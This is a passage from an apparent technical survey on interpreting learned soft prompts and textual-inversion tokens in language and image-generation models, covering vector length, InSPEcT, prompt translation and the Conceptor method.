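A token vector's length matters because each step inside a transformer layer adds an update of limited size to the vector it receives. An update of length 1 at a right angle turns a vector of length 0.4 by 68 degrees, but a vector of length 20 by only 3 degrees. The surrounding words therefore hardly change the direction of a very long vector, and the generator may omit the background or style that the user asked for.

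Several methods keep learned tokens closer to real words. Kim and colleagues fix the length of the token's vector and train only its direction, while pulling it towards a related word such as "dog". Perera and colleagues restrict the token to the space spanned by suitable adjectives, which raised its cosine similarity to them. *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) uses related words such as "cat" and "pet" as attractors during training.

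According to *An Image is Worth One Word*, tokens near real words are easier to combine with other words but miss details of the subject, while distant tokens reproduce the subject better but are harder to edit.

*Lego* (2023), which learns tokens for concepts such as "closed eyes", recommends watching the ten most and least similar words during training. This check is reasonable because the user supplies words that the token should approach. Someone who has only the finished token doesn't know those words.

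### Having the model describe the prompt

A language model that can follow a learned prompt may also be able to put it into words. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces a method for this called InSPEcT. It runs the learned prompt through the model and stores the resulting internal vectors from one layer. It then runs a second text that lists descriptions of other tasks and ends with placeholders, replacing the placeholders' vectors with the stored ones. The model continues the text with its own description of the learned prompt's task.

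One description of a prompt trained to classify film reviews was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions generally improved as the prompts became more accurate. They also exposed shortcuts that prompts used on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Prompts whose descriptions mentioned words known to correlate misleadingly with an answer relied more on those correlations.

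Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that InSPEcT works only with certain pairs of layers and gives nonsense with most. They instead trained a copy of the language model to translate learned prompts into text, using 539 tasks whose instructions they knew. To test a translation, they gave it to the original model as an ordinary prompt.

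The translations kept 32% of the learned prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. The tasks' true instructions did only somewhat better than the translations, so most of the loss comes from what a short description leaves out. The researchers note that their translator learned to describe the task but not how the prompt solves it.

A fluent translation of a learned prompt can still be wrong. The translator described the prompt for the five-grade film-review task as one that sorts sentences into invitations, requests to retweet and information. Neither study tried prompts trained to resemble an unrelated text, which would show whether descriptions are accurate when nearest words mislead.

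*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* gives Qwen3-VL the learned vectors, has it describe the objects it is detecting in each training image, and condenses the answers into one instruction. Without the learned vectors, this instruction matched the best automatic prompt search in the comparison. The model also sees the training images, so its descriptions may draw on them as well as on the prompt.

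### Choosing words that reproduce the images

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, choose words by their effect on the images instead of their closeness. Their method, Conceptor, explains what Stable Diffusion associates with a concept such as "a nurse". It builds a token from a weighted sum of vocabulary vectors:

w* = Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>, with every α<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0

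The program first generates 100 images of the concept and adds noise to them. A small network assigns a weight to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens, based on the token's vector. Training adjusts this network so that Stable Diffusion predicts the noise as accurately as possible when its prompt is the weighted sum of the token vectors. A second term in the loss pushes this sum towards the sum over only the 50 words with the largest weights, which form the explanation.

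On 188 concepts, images generated from these sums had an average CLIP similarity of 86.2 to the originals, compared with 79.1 for PEZ, the gradient search over tokens. In a user study, participants preferred Conceptor's words to those from PEZ and an image-captioning model in 70% of 160 responses.

For 28 professions, the researchers replaced Conceptor's vocabulary search with the 50 words that had the highest CLIP similarity to the average image. The similarity of the generated images fell from 87.0 to 80.1. The nearest words were related to the concept, but they reproduced its images less well than the words Conceptor chose for that purpose.

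The result is easy to test by changing one word's weight and regenerating the image with the same random seed. Removing "Trump" from the words for "a president" made the person in the picture look more like Obama. Lowering the weight of "stork" changed the structure of a construction crane, which suggests that the model mixes both meanings of "crane".

Each word's effect depends on the others in the sum, so the words still need careful interpretation. "Link" on its own produces a video-game character, but among the words for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides. The vocabulary also contains only single tokens, so "palm tree" cannot appear as one element.

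Conceptor starts from images of a known concept. An outsider could in principle apply it to an unknown image-generator token by first generating 100 images with that token. A CLIP classification prompt would need a different objective, such as matching the prompt's scores on a set of photographs.

### Vectors from an encoder and vectors free to lie anywhere

An encoder can produce only certain vectors, so a stored encoding always comes from some text, which an outsider can confirm by finding an exact match. A learned vector is limited only by its training. Textual inversion and CoOp train the vector to produce good pictures or correct answers, regardless of whether its nearest words fit. *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion* (2023) reports that training a token to match an image pushes it into sparse regions of CLIP's token space, unlike those encountered in CLIP's training.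 The nearest word there may be far away and unrelated.

An outsider can partly tell the two cases apart. A token vector that matches no row of the input table did not come from written text. A length of 20, where real tokens have 0.4, is another clear sign. But the nearest words can mislead even when a vector has a normal length and a close neighbour, since the GPT-2 prompts stayed close to real words and still did something unrelated to them.

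The text encoder's output for a learned prompt falls between the two cases. An outsider can compare it with text vectors, but the encoder computed it from inputs that no written text can supply, so even searching every possible text might not turn up an exact match.
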